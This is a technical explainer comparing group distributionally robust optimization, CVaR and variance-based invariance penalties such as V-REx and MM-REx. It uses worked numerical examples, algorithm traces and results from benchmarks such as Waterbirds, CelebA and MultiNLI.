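# Group distributionally robust optimization versus variance-based invariance penalties

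## What problem do the two objectives try to solve?

A machine-learning model trained on data from several sources, such as hospitals, countries or cameras, can have a low average error but still do badly on some of those sources, and even worse on data from a new one. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) and variance-based invariance penalties are two training methods that try to solve this problem. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, while group DRO minimizes the error on whichever source the model handles worst. A variance penalty keeps the average but adds a penalty for differences in error between sources, so training favours models whose error is about the same on all of them.

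The usual illustration uses photographs of cows, which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave to a commercial image-tagging service in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. The service returned "cow" with confidence 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture. For one seaside picture, its top five labels included water and beach but no animal, and for another, the closest label was "mammal". In their main experiment, they trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine other locations in the same region. The species and their overall proportions were much the same, so a change in the animals probably does not explain the gap.

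A network learns to use grass as a cue for cows because grass gives the right answer for most training pictures of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this problem. They pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, mostly matching the bird to its habitat. A network trained in the usual way classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% for the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately.

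Image models have improved greatly since then, but size alone has not removed the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images to text. One test uses pictures of city and country cars in which both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead the model. Across the models, parameter count had a rank correlation of 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on this test and 0.68 with ordinary accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst groups. The amount of training data correlated more strongly with worst-group accuracy than model size did, at 0.41.

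### Environments, risks and shortcuts

An *environment*, or *group*, is a labelled part of the training data with its own distribution $P_e$. It might be one hospital, or one combination of label and background, such as cows on sand. A predictor $f$ has a *risk* in each environment, which is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the correct label and the loss $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate. For $m$ training environments, $\bar R$ is the mean of the risks and $s$ is their standard deviation.

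Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all training examples, so each environment counts in proportion to its size. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. A model could get all 56 wrong and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy. When all environments have the same number of examples, ERM minimizes $\bar R$, and the examples below assume that case.

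Pooling data from different environments destroys the information carried by the environment labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries, with green pasture behind the cow 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The pooled photographs show a strong link between cows and grass, but keeping the two sets separate also reveals that its strength differs between the countries. Grass is a *spurious feature*, an input feature whose relation to the label changes between environments. An *invariant predictor* relies only on relations that hold in every environment, such as the one between a cow's shape and the label "cow".

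The same paper has a small numerical example. A quantity $X_1$ influences the target $Y$, and $Y$ in turn influences $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1).$$

There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone has coefficient 1 in both. The best prediction from both inputs puts a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$, which is 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. So $X_2$ is spurious, but using it with $X_1$ lowers the expected squared error from 10 and 20 to below 1 in both environments. ERM will therefore give $X_2$ a large weight. If an outside intervention fixes $X_2$ at a million in some later environment, the ERM predictor is off by more than 900,000, while the one that uses only $X_1$ works as well as before.

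The invariant predictor's two risks are 10 and 20, so an invariant predictor need not be an *equal-risk predictor*, meaning one whose risk is the same in every environment considered. Equal risk can be a sign of invariance, but only when the environments are about equally hard.

### New proportions and new environments

Data can change after training in two quite different ways. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, describes both with one formula. It treats the training data as a mixture $\sum_e q_e P_e$, where the weight $q_e$ is the share of environment $e$.

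In a *subpopulation shift*, every environment at deployment already appeared in training, and only the environments' shares of the data change. *WILDS* gives the example of online comments that mention different demographic groups, some of them rare in the training data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a clinical example, in which each group consists of the patients who had a particular combination of medical tests. The groups' shares in the training data reflect how often doctors ordered each combination, and they may change as clinical practice changes. Under new shares $q_e$, a predictor's risk is $\sum_e q_e R_e$, a weighted average of the environment risks $R_e$, which can be estimated from the training data. This average cannot exceed the largest risk in it, so a low worst-group risk keeps the overall risk low under every possible change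 of shares.

In *domain generalization*, a model is deployed in environments that were absent from training. For example, a tumour detector trained at some hospitals is used at a different one, or an animal classifier is used with a camera in a new place. The training risks alone don't bound the risk in the new environment, because the new hospital may resemble a mixture of the old ones, or it may have a scanner that breaks a regularity they all shared. Any guarantee therefore requires an assumption about what stays fixed between training and deployment.

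Real cases often involve both new environments and known groups. In a satellite image dataset from Koh and colleagues, the test images come from later years than the training images (new environments) but from the same world regions (known groups). In their illustration, a model classifies land use correctly for 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, draws a rule of thumb from this distinction. Minimizing the worst group's risk is natural when the environments are subpopulations whose shares may change. An invariance objective is natural when the environments differ in nuisance correlations, such as grass behind cows, while the underlying rule stays the same. If the environments are arbitrary slices of a dataset, unrelated to the shift that will occur, either objective may make the model robust to the wrong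 thing.

### Four risks and three objectives

Suppose a model has risks of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35 in four equally large environments. The mean is 0.20 and the maximum is 0.35. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

$$s^2 = \frac{0.01 + 0.0025 + 0 + 0.0225}{4} = 0.00875.$$

ERM reduces the mean risk:

$$\min_f \bar R(f), \quad \text{here } 0.20.$$

Group DRO reduces the largest risk:

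$$\min_f \max_e R_e(f), \quad \text{here } 0.35.$$

(Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over a worst fraction and so falls between the mean and the maximum.) The variance penalty reduces the mean risk plus a multiple of the variance:

$$\min_f \; \bar R(f) + \beta s^2(f), \quad \text{here } 0.20 + 0.00875\,\beta.$$

The person training the model chooses $\beta \ge 0$. At $\beta=0$ the objective is ERM, and at $\beta=10$ its value here is 0.2875. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) introduced the best-known version, V-REx. V-REx adds up the risks instead of averaging them, which only rescales $\beta$, so with four environments a $\beta$ of 40 in that paper is a $\beta$ of 10 here.

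Ensuring that no group does badly is different from making all groups do equally well, but the two are easily confused. Even *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* introduces group DRO as a way to promote equal performance, right before a formula that minimizes the worst risk. Suppose a second model has a risk of 0.35 in all four environments. Its maximum risk is the same as the first model's, so the two tie under group DRO. Its variance is zero, so it has the better penalized objective once $\beta$ exceeds about 17, although it is worse in three environments and better in none. Similarly, if the original model improves only in its best environment, from 0.10 to 0.02, the mean risk falls to 0.18 and no environment gets worse. But the variance rises to 0.01395, so the penalized objective gets worse for any $\beta$ above about 4.

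Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the first of these outcomes "levelling down": reaching equality by making the better-off groups worse off. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, showed that a model with the lowest possible maximum group error is at least as good for every group as any model with equal errors. If a model has the same error for every group, that error is also its maximum. The minimax model's maximum is no higher, so no group has a higher error under the minimax model.

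*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) observes that once the largest risk is as low as it can go, worst-case training leaves the other groups' risks undetermined. It proposes minimizing the second-highest error next, then the third, and so on. Better worst-group performance also does not reliably bring parity. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, reports experiments in which it did not bring parity and others in which it helped.

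Krueger and colleagues equalize risks as a means of finding a classifier that works in new environments. On the cow pictures from the two countries, a classifier that uses only grass errs on 20% in one country and 10% in the other. Suppose the best classifier that uses shape errs on 25% in both. ERM and group DRO both select the grass classifier, because its mean and maximum risks are lower. With $\beta$ above 40, the variance penalty selects the shape classifier, which does worse in both training countries but much better in a third country where cows live on sand. The grass classifier's unequal risks are evidence that it depends on something unstable, but this evidence may be unreliable in practice, because risks can also differ when one environment is simply noisier.

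### Where the two ideas come from

The worst-case objective comes from robust optimization, the study of decisions that hold up under the worst conditions in a specified set. It reached machine learning partly through research on fairness. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) considered speech recognizers that work well overall but poorly for minority accents. They worried that badly served users would leave, so the next training set would contain fewer of them and the retrained model would serve them even worse. To prevent this, they controlled the worst group's risk, which they linked to John Rawls's difference principle that a just arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Their method did not require knowing who belonged to which group. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large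 neural networks in 2019, assumes that the groups are known.

The idea of invariance comes from the study of cause and effect. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) traces it to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who wrote about the "autonomy" of causal relations in 1944. If a prediction uses all the direct causes of a target, then interfering with other variables, or with the causes themselves, does not change the relation between causes and target. Peters and colleagues used this property to look for causes. They searched for sets of variables whose relation to the target stays the same across experimental settings, because the true causes should be among them. This search needs meaningful variables, which pixels are not, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a network learn a representation of the input for which the same final classifier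 is optimal in every environment.

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues connected the two lines of work by replacing that condition with a simpler one, that risks be similar across training environments. They presented this as an extension of group DRO in which the worst case also covers environments that extrapolate beyond the training ones.

The two objectives' common origin leaves several questions open. How does one minimize a maximum by gradient descent, and how does CVaR relate to the two objectives? When is penalizing the variance equivalent to guarding against a worst case, and do the objectives then select the same predictor? Which works better in an environment that wasn't sampled, and what happens when some environments are harder than others? What do the objectives do when a network is large enough to fit every training example, so that all the training risks are close to zero and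 there is almost nothing left to minimize or equalize? How much average performance does each objective give up, and which does better on real data?

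## How does group DRO minimize the worst risk, and where does CVaR fit?

Group DRO belongs to a family of methods, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), that start from an *uncertainty set*: a set of distributions that the model might face after training. Each method looks for the model whose risk is lowest on the worst distribution in its set. A very broad set makes the model prepare for data that will never occur, so Sagawa and colleagues use only the convex mixtures of the training groups:

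$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e P_e \;:\; q_e \ge 0,\ \sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e = 1\Big\}.$$

This set covers every subpopulation shift, but nothing that would be new inside a group, such as a different camera.

Although the set is infinite, its worst member is always a single group (or a tie between groups). Take the four risks from before, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35. Moving a tenth of the weight from the third group to the fourth raises the mixture's risk by 0.1 × (0.35 − 0.20) = 0.015. As long as any weight remains on a better group, moving it to the worst one raises the risk further, so the worst mixture has all its weight on the fourth group. This gives

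$$\min_f \max_{q} \sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e R_e(f) \;=\; \min_f \max_{e} R_e(f).$$

The right-hand side is the group DRO objective. The left-hand side is more useful for training because it expresses the maximum as a weighted average with adjustable weights.

### Training with moving weights

One way to minimize the worst risk is to find the worst group at each step and train only on that group. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) used a method of this kind, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. A model with one parameter $\theta$ and two groups shows what can go wrong. Let the risks be $R_1=\theta^2$ and $R_2=(1-\theta)^2$. The larger risk is smallest at $\theta=1/2$, where both risks equal 0.25. But neither group's gradient is zero there, so training only on the worse group makes $\theta$ oscillate around $1/2$ unless the steps shrink. With half the weight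 on each group, the two gradients cancel at $\theta=1/2$. Training therefore often needs weight on several groups, even though the worst mixture for any one model is a single group.

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm finds such weights gradually. It starts with $q_e = 1/m$ for every group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, each with equal probability, and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
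2. Raise that group's weight according to the loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\big(\eta_q\, \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x),y)$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change. Step 2 is *exponentiated gradient ascent*. The derivative of the weighted average with respect to $q_g$ is the risk of group $g$, so the step uses the group risks to change the weights in a direction that increases the average. Multiplying the weights instead of adding to them keeps them positive.

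As a worked example, call the four groups A, B, C and D, in order of risk. Suppose each draw returns a loss equal to the group's current risk, and set $\eta_q=1$, which is large enough to make the changes visible.

| Update | Group drawn | Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | D | 0.35 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.321 |
| 2 | A | 0.10 | 0.244 | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.314 |
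| 3 | D | 0.30 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.382 |

In the first update, D's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.35} = 1.419$, from 0.250 to 0.355. The weights now add up to 1.105, and dividing by that gives 0.321 for D and 0.226 for each of the others. The model then takes a step on D's example, scaled by 0.321. The second draw is from A, whose weight rises even though A has the lowest risk. By the third draw, the model's loss on D has fallen to 0.30, so D's weight grows by a smaller factor, 1.350.

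After three updates, A has more weight than B or C only because neither has been sampled yet. If the risks stayed at their starting values and each group were sampled 20 times, the weights would be proportional to $e^{20R_e}$, and D would have 93% of the total weight. In real training, D's risk falls as its weight rises, until another group becomes the worst and starts to gain weight.

Practical versions use small batches instead of single examples. Sagawa and colleagues found that the extra bookkeeping increased running time by less than 5% over ordinary training. The loss must have a useful gradient, which accuracy lacks because it changes in jumps. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026), which trains for the worst group under privacy constraints, therefore follows the usual practice of minimizing a continuous loss, even though its goal is high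 accuracy in the worst group. The group with the highest loss is usually, but not always, the one with the lowest accuracy.

Fixing the weights in advance would be simpler, but it can't always produce the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters, some fixed weighting has the group DRO solution among its minimizers, as equal weights do in the $\theta$ example, though finding that weighting means solving the group DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such a weighting may not exist. In their counterexample, with two data points, the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

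They also tested a common shortcut, sampling every group equally often. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, close to group DRO's 91.4%. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut's worst-group accuracy there was 64.8%, below ordinary training's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%. The MultiNLI groups differ in how hard they are to fit, and equal sampling doesn't adjust for that.

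### How fast does it converge?

Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap, after $T$ steps, between the model's worst-group risk and the lowest worst-group risk that any parameters could achieve. Sagawa and colleagues proved that

$$\text{expected } \varepsilon_T \;\le\; \frac{mK}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad K = \sqrt{40\,(r^2G^2 + L^2\log m)},$$

where $r$, $G$ and $L$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The result applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, not to their final values, and it requires a convex loss. Linear and logistic regression satisfy that condition. Neural networks do not, and for them the case for the algorithm is that it has worked well in experiments. (Large networks also need strong regularization before the objective makes much difference.)

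The factor $m$ in front of $K$ can be avoided. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, traced it to the uniform sampling in step 1. Each step samples only one of the $m$ groups, and the analysis scales the result up by $m$ to account for the rest, which makes the estimates very noisy. To bring the gap down to $\varepsilon$, the original algorithm needs on the order of $m^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Drawing one example from every group at each step reduces this to $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$, a tenth as many when there are ten groups. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$.

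The second algorithm needs the same total number of examples but draws only one per step. It samples groups according to their current weights, so it draws more often from groups with larger weights. It updates those weights with a method from research on multi-armed bandits, in which a gambler sees only the payoff of the slot machine just played.

Both algorithms assume an unlimited supply of examples from every group. If the groups differ in size, stopping when the smallest one runs out wastes the larger groups' extra data, so Zhang and colleagues take bigger batches from bigger groups. Under suitable conditions, a group with $n_i$ examples then gets an error of order $\log m/\sqrt{n_i}$, nearly as good as training on that group alone. This holds for groups up to the square of the smallest group's size, so if the smallest group has 100 examples, the others can have up to 10,000.

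Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, reduced the computation needed for problems with very many groups. Their method replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation and repeatedly minimizes it within a small ball around the current parameters. With $N$ training examples and $m$ groups, it needs about $N\varepsilon^{-2/3}+\varepsilon^{-2}$ evaluations of the loss or its gradient, compared with $m\varepsilon^{-2}$ for the best earlier method that works with group weights. For 100,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs fewer evaluations only when there are more than about 200 groups, and Waterbirds has four. All these improvements also assume convex losses, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a neural network will train.

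### CVaR: averaging a worst fraction

Group DRO minimizes only the worst group's risk, which can be a problem if that group is small or unusually noisy. One variant uses excess risk, a group's risk minus the lowest risk achievable there, to account for differences in noise. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead averages risk over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the environments, so a single environment has less influence. CVaR comes from finance, where, as *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) notes, it is also called expected shortfall and describes the market risk of a portfolio.

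For $m$ equally weighted environments, when $\alpha m$ is a whole number, CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the mean of the $\alpha m$ largest risks. Two other forms are equivalent and also cover the remaining values of $\alpha$. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state both for single training examples, and for environments they read

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{t}\Big\{t + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\max(R_e - t,\,0)\Big\} = \max_{q}\Big\{\sum_{e=1}^{m} q_eR_e \;:\; 0\le q_e\le \frac{1}{\alpha m},\ \sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e=1\Big\}.$$

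The first, the threshold form, takes a threshold $t$ and adds the amounts by which risks exceed it, multiplied by $1/(\alpha m)$. The second, the dual form, is the group DRO maximization with every weight capped at $1/(\alpha m)$. Some papers, such as *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026), use $\alpha$ for the fraction left out of the average, so $\alpha = 0.95$ in those papers means $\alpha = 0.05$ here.

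For the worst half of the four environments, the tail average is (0.20 + 0.35)/2 = 0.275. In the threshold form, $t=0.20$ gives 0.20 + ½ × 0.15 = 0.275. Any $t$ between 0.15 and 0.20 gives the same value, while $t = 0.10$ gives 0.30 and $t=0.30$ gives 0.325. In the dual form no weight may exceed 1/2, so the worst choice puts half on 0.35 and half on 0.20, for 0.275 again. Other values of $\alpha$ fill in the range from the mean to the maximum:

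| α | Cap on each weight | Worst weights for risks 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.200 |
| 3/4 | 1/3 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.233 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.275 |
| 3/8 | 2/3 | 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.300 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.350 |

At $\alpha=1$ the cap forces equal weights, and CVaR is the mean. At $\alpha=1/4$ or lower, the cap has no effect and CVaR is the group DRO objective. The cap also gives a practical way to choose $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1/2$ and four environments, CVaR is the model's highest risk on any mixture in which no environment supplies more than half of the data. Someone confident of that limit does not need to protect against a population made up entirely of group D.

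### Tails of environments and tails of examples

The same formulas work with the losses of $N$ single examples in place of the $m$ environment risks. This gives a different objective, though both are called CVaR. The example-level version is attractive mainly because it needs no group labels.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) state in *DORO* that if every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the worst group's risk cannot exceed the example-level CVaR at $\alpha$. This CVaR is the average loss over the worst $\alpha$ fraction of examples, so no group at least that large can have a higher average loss. Minimizing it therefore lowers an upper bound on the risk of every such group, including groups nobody has identified.

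The example-level version is also easy to train. One can sort a batch of examples by loss and take a gradient step on the worst fraction $\alpha$. This slightly underestimates the true CVaR because a small batch often misses the most extreme losses. Levy and colleagues proved that the error shrinks as batches grow, and in their experiments it was negligible with batches as small as 10. For convex losses, a refined version needs on the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ gradient evaluations, regardless of dataset size. The threshold form is harder to use with environments, as Sagawa and colleagues point out. An environment whose true risk is just below the threshold should contribute nothing, but noisy estimates of its risk will sometimes land above the threshold and contribute a positive amount. Estimates below the threshold contribute zero, so the errors don't cancel.

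The guarantee can be very loose. Suppose the four risks are error rates in equally large groups, so the model gets 20% of all examples wrong. The worst quarter of the examples contains all of these errors plus a few correct answers, so its average loss is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80, while the worst group's error rate is only 0.35. A second model with an error rate of 0.21 in every group is much better by group DRO's criterion, the worst-group risk (0.21 against 0.35), but has a worse example-level CVaR (0.84 against 0.80).

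When every loss is 0 or 1, example-level CVaR equals the average error divided by $\alpha$, up to a limit of 1, so below that limit it ranks models exactly as average error does. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a result of this kind for a broad family of objectives that reweight single examples. Training uses continuous losses, for which the rankings can differ, but they showed that these objectives still tend towards the best classifier for the training distribution. They attribute this to an overly flexible uncertainty set, which includes any reweighting of examples within a certain distance. They recommend making assumptions about how the data can shift, and known groups provide one such assumption.

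Continuous losses bring another difficulty, because the examples with the highest losses include mislabelled and hopelessly ambiguous ones. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* describes an extreme case, in which a language model trained to do well on the sentences with the highest loss can end up favouring invalid sentences at the expense of valid ones. The paper therefore applies CVaR to topics instead of sentences, since a few garbled sentences barely change a topic's average loss.

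Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of bad examples on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Training with example-level CVaR gave lower accuracy than ERM, and the accuracy fluctuated widely during training. They then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, chosen for high loss under ERM, and training became stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels reduced CVaR's performance much more than ERM's, which dropped only slightly.

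The DORO method discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and applies CVaR to the rest. On CelebA, where the model predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% with ERM, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with DORO. On CivilComments, where the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, CVaR did no better than ERM (63.9% versus 64.6%), while DORO reached 68.0%.

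Loss alone can't distinguish a mislabelled photograph from a correctly labelled one of a rare kind, so DORO may discard some of the examples it is supposed to help. In one CelebA experiment the best value of $\epsilon$ was 0.005, while the smallest group makes up about 0.008 of the data, so in principle the filter could remove more than half of that group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also criticizes DORO's theoretical guarantee for limiting how extreme the losses may be, where robust statistics normally makes assumptions about the data themselves. For estimating a mean, this limit is a stronger condition on the data than it first appears.

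### When group labels are missing or uncertain

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and labels are expensive, but they don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment, in which the groups combine hair colour and gender, without the gender label. Instead, they gave the algorithm a related label for wearing lipstick and four distracting ones, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which combined with hair colour to make 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

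Group DRO can also be adapted to use far fewer group labels. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a small classifier to predict each example's group and use its probabilities instead of a definite label. A bird in front of both water and trees can then count partly towards each background's group. On CelebA, they reached 89.4% worst-group accuracy with 988 group labels, while group DRO reached 88.7% with 182,637.

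Other methods train without group labels. *AIA²* (2026), a paper on rare subgroups, describes two common baselines of this kind. GEORGE clusters a trained network's internal representations within each class and treats the clusters as groups. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. Just Train Twice still needs some group labels to choose its settings. Zhai and colleagues had the same difficulty with DORO, as none of the ways they tried to select a model without group labels was satisfactory.

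Recent work tries to remove this dependence or to learn the groups directly. *ProME* (2026) constructs environments from only inputs and class labels, and selects its final model without group labels from the training data. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) learns hidden groups together with the predictor and aims for a low worst-group risk, but the learned groups need not match the groups later used for evaluation.

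Even with reliable labels, a group's distribution may be uncertain because its sample is small or its population changes. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) represent each group by a set of distributions close to its data in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*. Their algorithm first shifts each training example in the direction that raises its loss, with a penalty for moving it far, and then updates the group weights and the model much as before.

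Omitting a group can be worse than including an imprecise one. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, proved that any division of the data into groups includes at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups or some group DRO solution does worse on the omitted group than ERM does. With two groups, a model that improves on ERM in the remaining group must do worse than ERM in the omitted one, because ERM has the lowest average risk.

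The theorem doesn't imply that omissions usually do harm, and incomplete labels still helped in the experiments. On CivilComments, with labels only for comments that mention Black people, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 66.7% across all identity groups, compared with 48.0% for ERM and 57.1% for example-level CVaR.

Without group labels, CVaR was unreliable. Its worst-group accuracy beat ERM's on three of seven datasets, including Waterbirds (75.5% against 69.1%), but was far lower on MultiNLI (48.2% against 66.4%) and on MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records (38.3% against 72.1%). How the final model was selected explains some of this. When Gourabathina and colleagues tuned CVaR on MIMIC-IV with race labels for the validation data, its worst-group accuracy rose to 76.3%. Without group labels, their own method, which makes a small correction to a trained classifier based on the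 examples it is least likely to get right, had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of the seven datasets.

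## When is a variance penalty the same as guarding against the worst case?

Group DRO minimizes a weighted average of the environment risks and adjusts the weights during training. V-REx uses a variance penalty instead of explicit weights, but each of its gradient steps is also a step on a weighted average of the risks, so we can compare the two methods by their weights.

### The weights inside V-REx

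Write the V-REx objective as $J=\bar R+\beta s^2$. Its gradient depends on how much $J$ changes when one risk $R_e$ changes and the others stay fixed. The mean $\bar R$ changes at a rate of $1/m$. The variance changes at a rate of $2(R_e-\bar R)/m$. (Raising $R_e$ also moves the mean, but this has no first-order effect on the variance, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero.) Therefore

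$$\nabla J=\sum_{e=1}^m w_e\nabla R_e,\qquad w_e=\frac1m\big(1+2\beta(R_e-\bar R)\big).$$

The weights add up to one. An environment with average risk has the weight $1/m$, as in ERM, while harder environments have more and easier ones less. For the four risks used so far, the weights relative to ERM's are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| β = 0 (ERM) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
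| β = 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| β = 10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

At $\beta=5$, environment A has zero weight in the gradient step. At $\beta=10$ its weight is negative, so A's term in the gradient pushes the model towards a higher risk on A. Any environment whose risk is more than $1/(2\beta)$ below the mean gets a negative weight.

Whether A's risk rises also depends on the other environments, since they all share the model's parameters. If the four gradients were identical, the step would be the same as ERM's and every risk would fall. But if some parameter affected only A, training would change it in the direction that raises A's risk, with no benefit to B, C or D.

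Krueger and colleagues accept this consequence in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. They argue that raising the lowest risk can be necessary for good performance in new environments, as with the cow classifier that uses shape instead of grass.

Economists have studied the same effect in portfolio choice, where an investor may value a random payoff $f$ at $\mathbb E[f]-\frac\theta2\mathrm{Var}[f]$. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) gives the derivative of this value as $1-\theta(f-\mathbb E[f])$, which has the same form as the V-REx weight, with the sign reversed because payoffs are good and risks are bad. The derivative is negative in any state where the payoff is more than $1/\theta$ above the mean, so the investor would rather receive less money in that state, even with nothing in return. One remedy is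 the monotone mean-variance preference. According to *Continuous Time Portfolio Choice Under Monotone Preferences with Quadratic Penalty* (2014), it agrees with the original preference wherever the original treats more money as better, and it is the best approximation to the original among preferences that always treat more money as better.

This behaviour is clearly a defect for an investor, but for a model that depends on whether the goal is to perform well in the training environments.

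The weights in group DRO and CVaR are never negative. Group DRO's are shares of a mixture, and CVaR's lie between 0 and $1/(\alpha m)$, so lowering an environment's risk can't make either objective worse. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) also requires non-negative weights, and proves that guarding against the worst mixture of environments is still the same as guarding against the worst single environment when regret replaces risk.

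### MM-REx: a worst case with negative weights

Krueger and colleagues' *minimax risk extrapolation* (MM-REx) brings negative weights into the worst case itself. It is group DRO with a different lower limit on the weights:

$$\max_q\Big\{\sum_{e=1}^m q_eR_e\;:\;q_e\ge\lambda_{\min},\ \sum_{e=1}^m q_e=1\Big\}.$$

To find the maximum, give every environment the smallest permitted weight, $\lambda_{\min}$, and add the remaining $1-m\lambda_{\min}$ to the one with the highest risk. The objective then equals

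$$\bar R+(1-m\lambda_{\min})\,(R_{\max}-\bar R).$$

At $\lambda_{\min}=1/m$, all the weights are equal and the objective is ERM's. At $\lambda_{\min}=0$ it is group DRO's, and below zero it extrapolates. For the four risks and $\lambda_{\min}=-1/4$, the weights are −0.25 on A, B and C and 1.75 on D, and the objective is 0.20 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.50. This is higher than every training risk, which is impossible for a weighted average with no negative weights. As $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, the objective grows without limit unless all the risks are equal.

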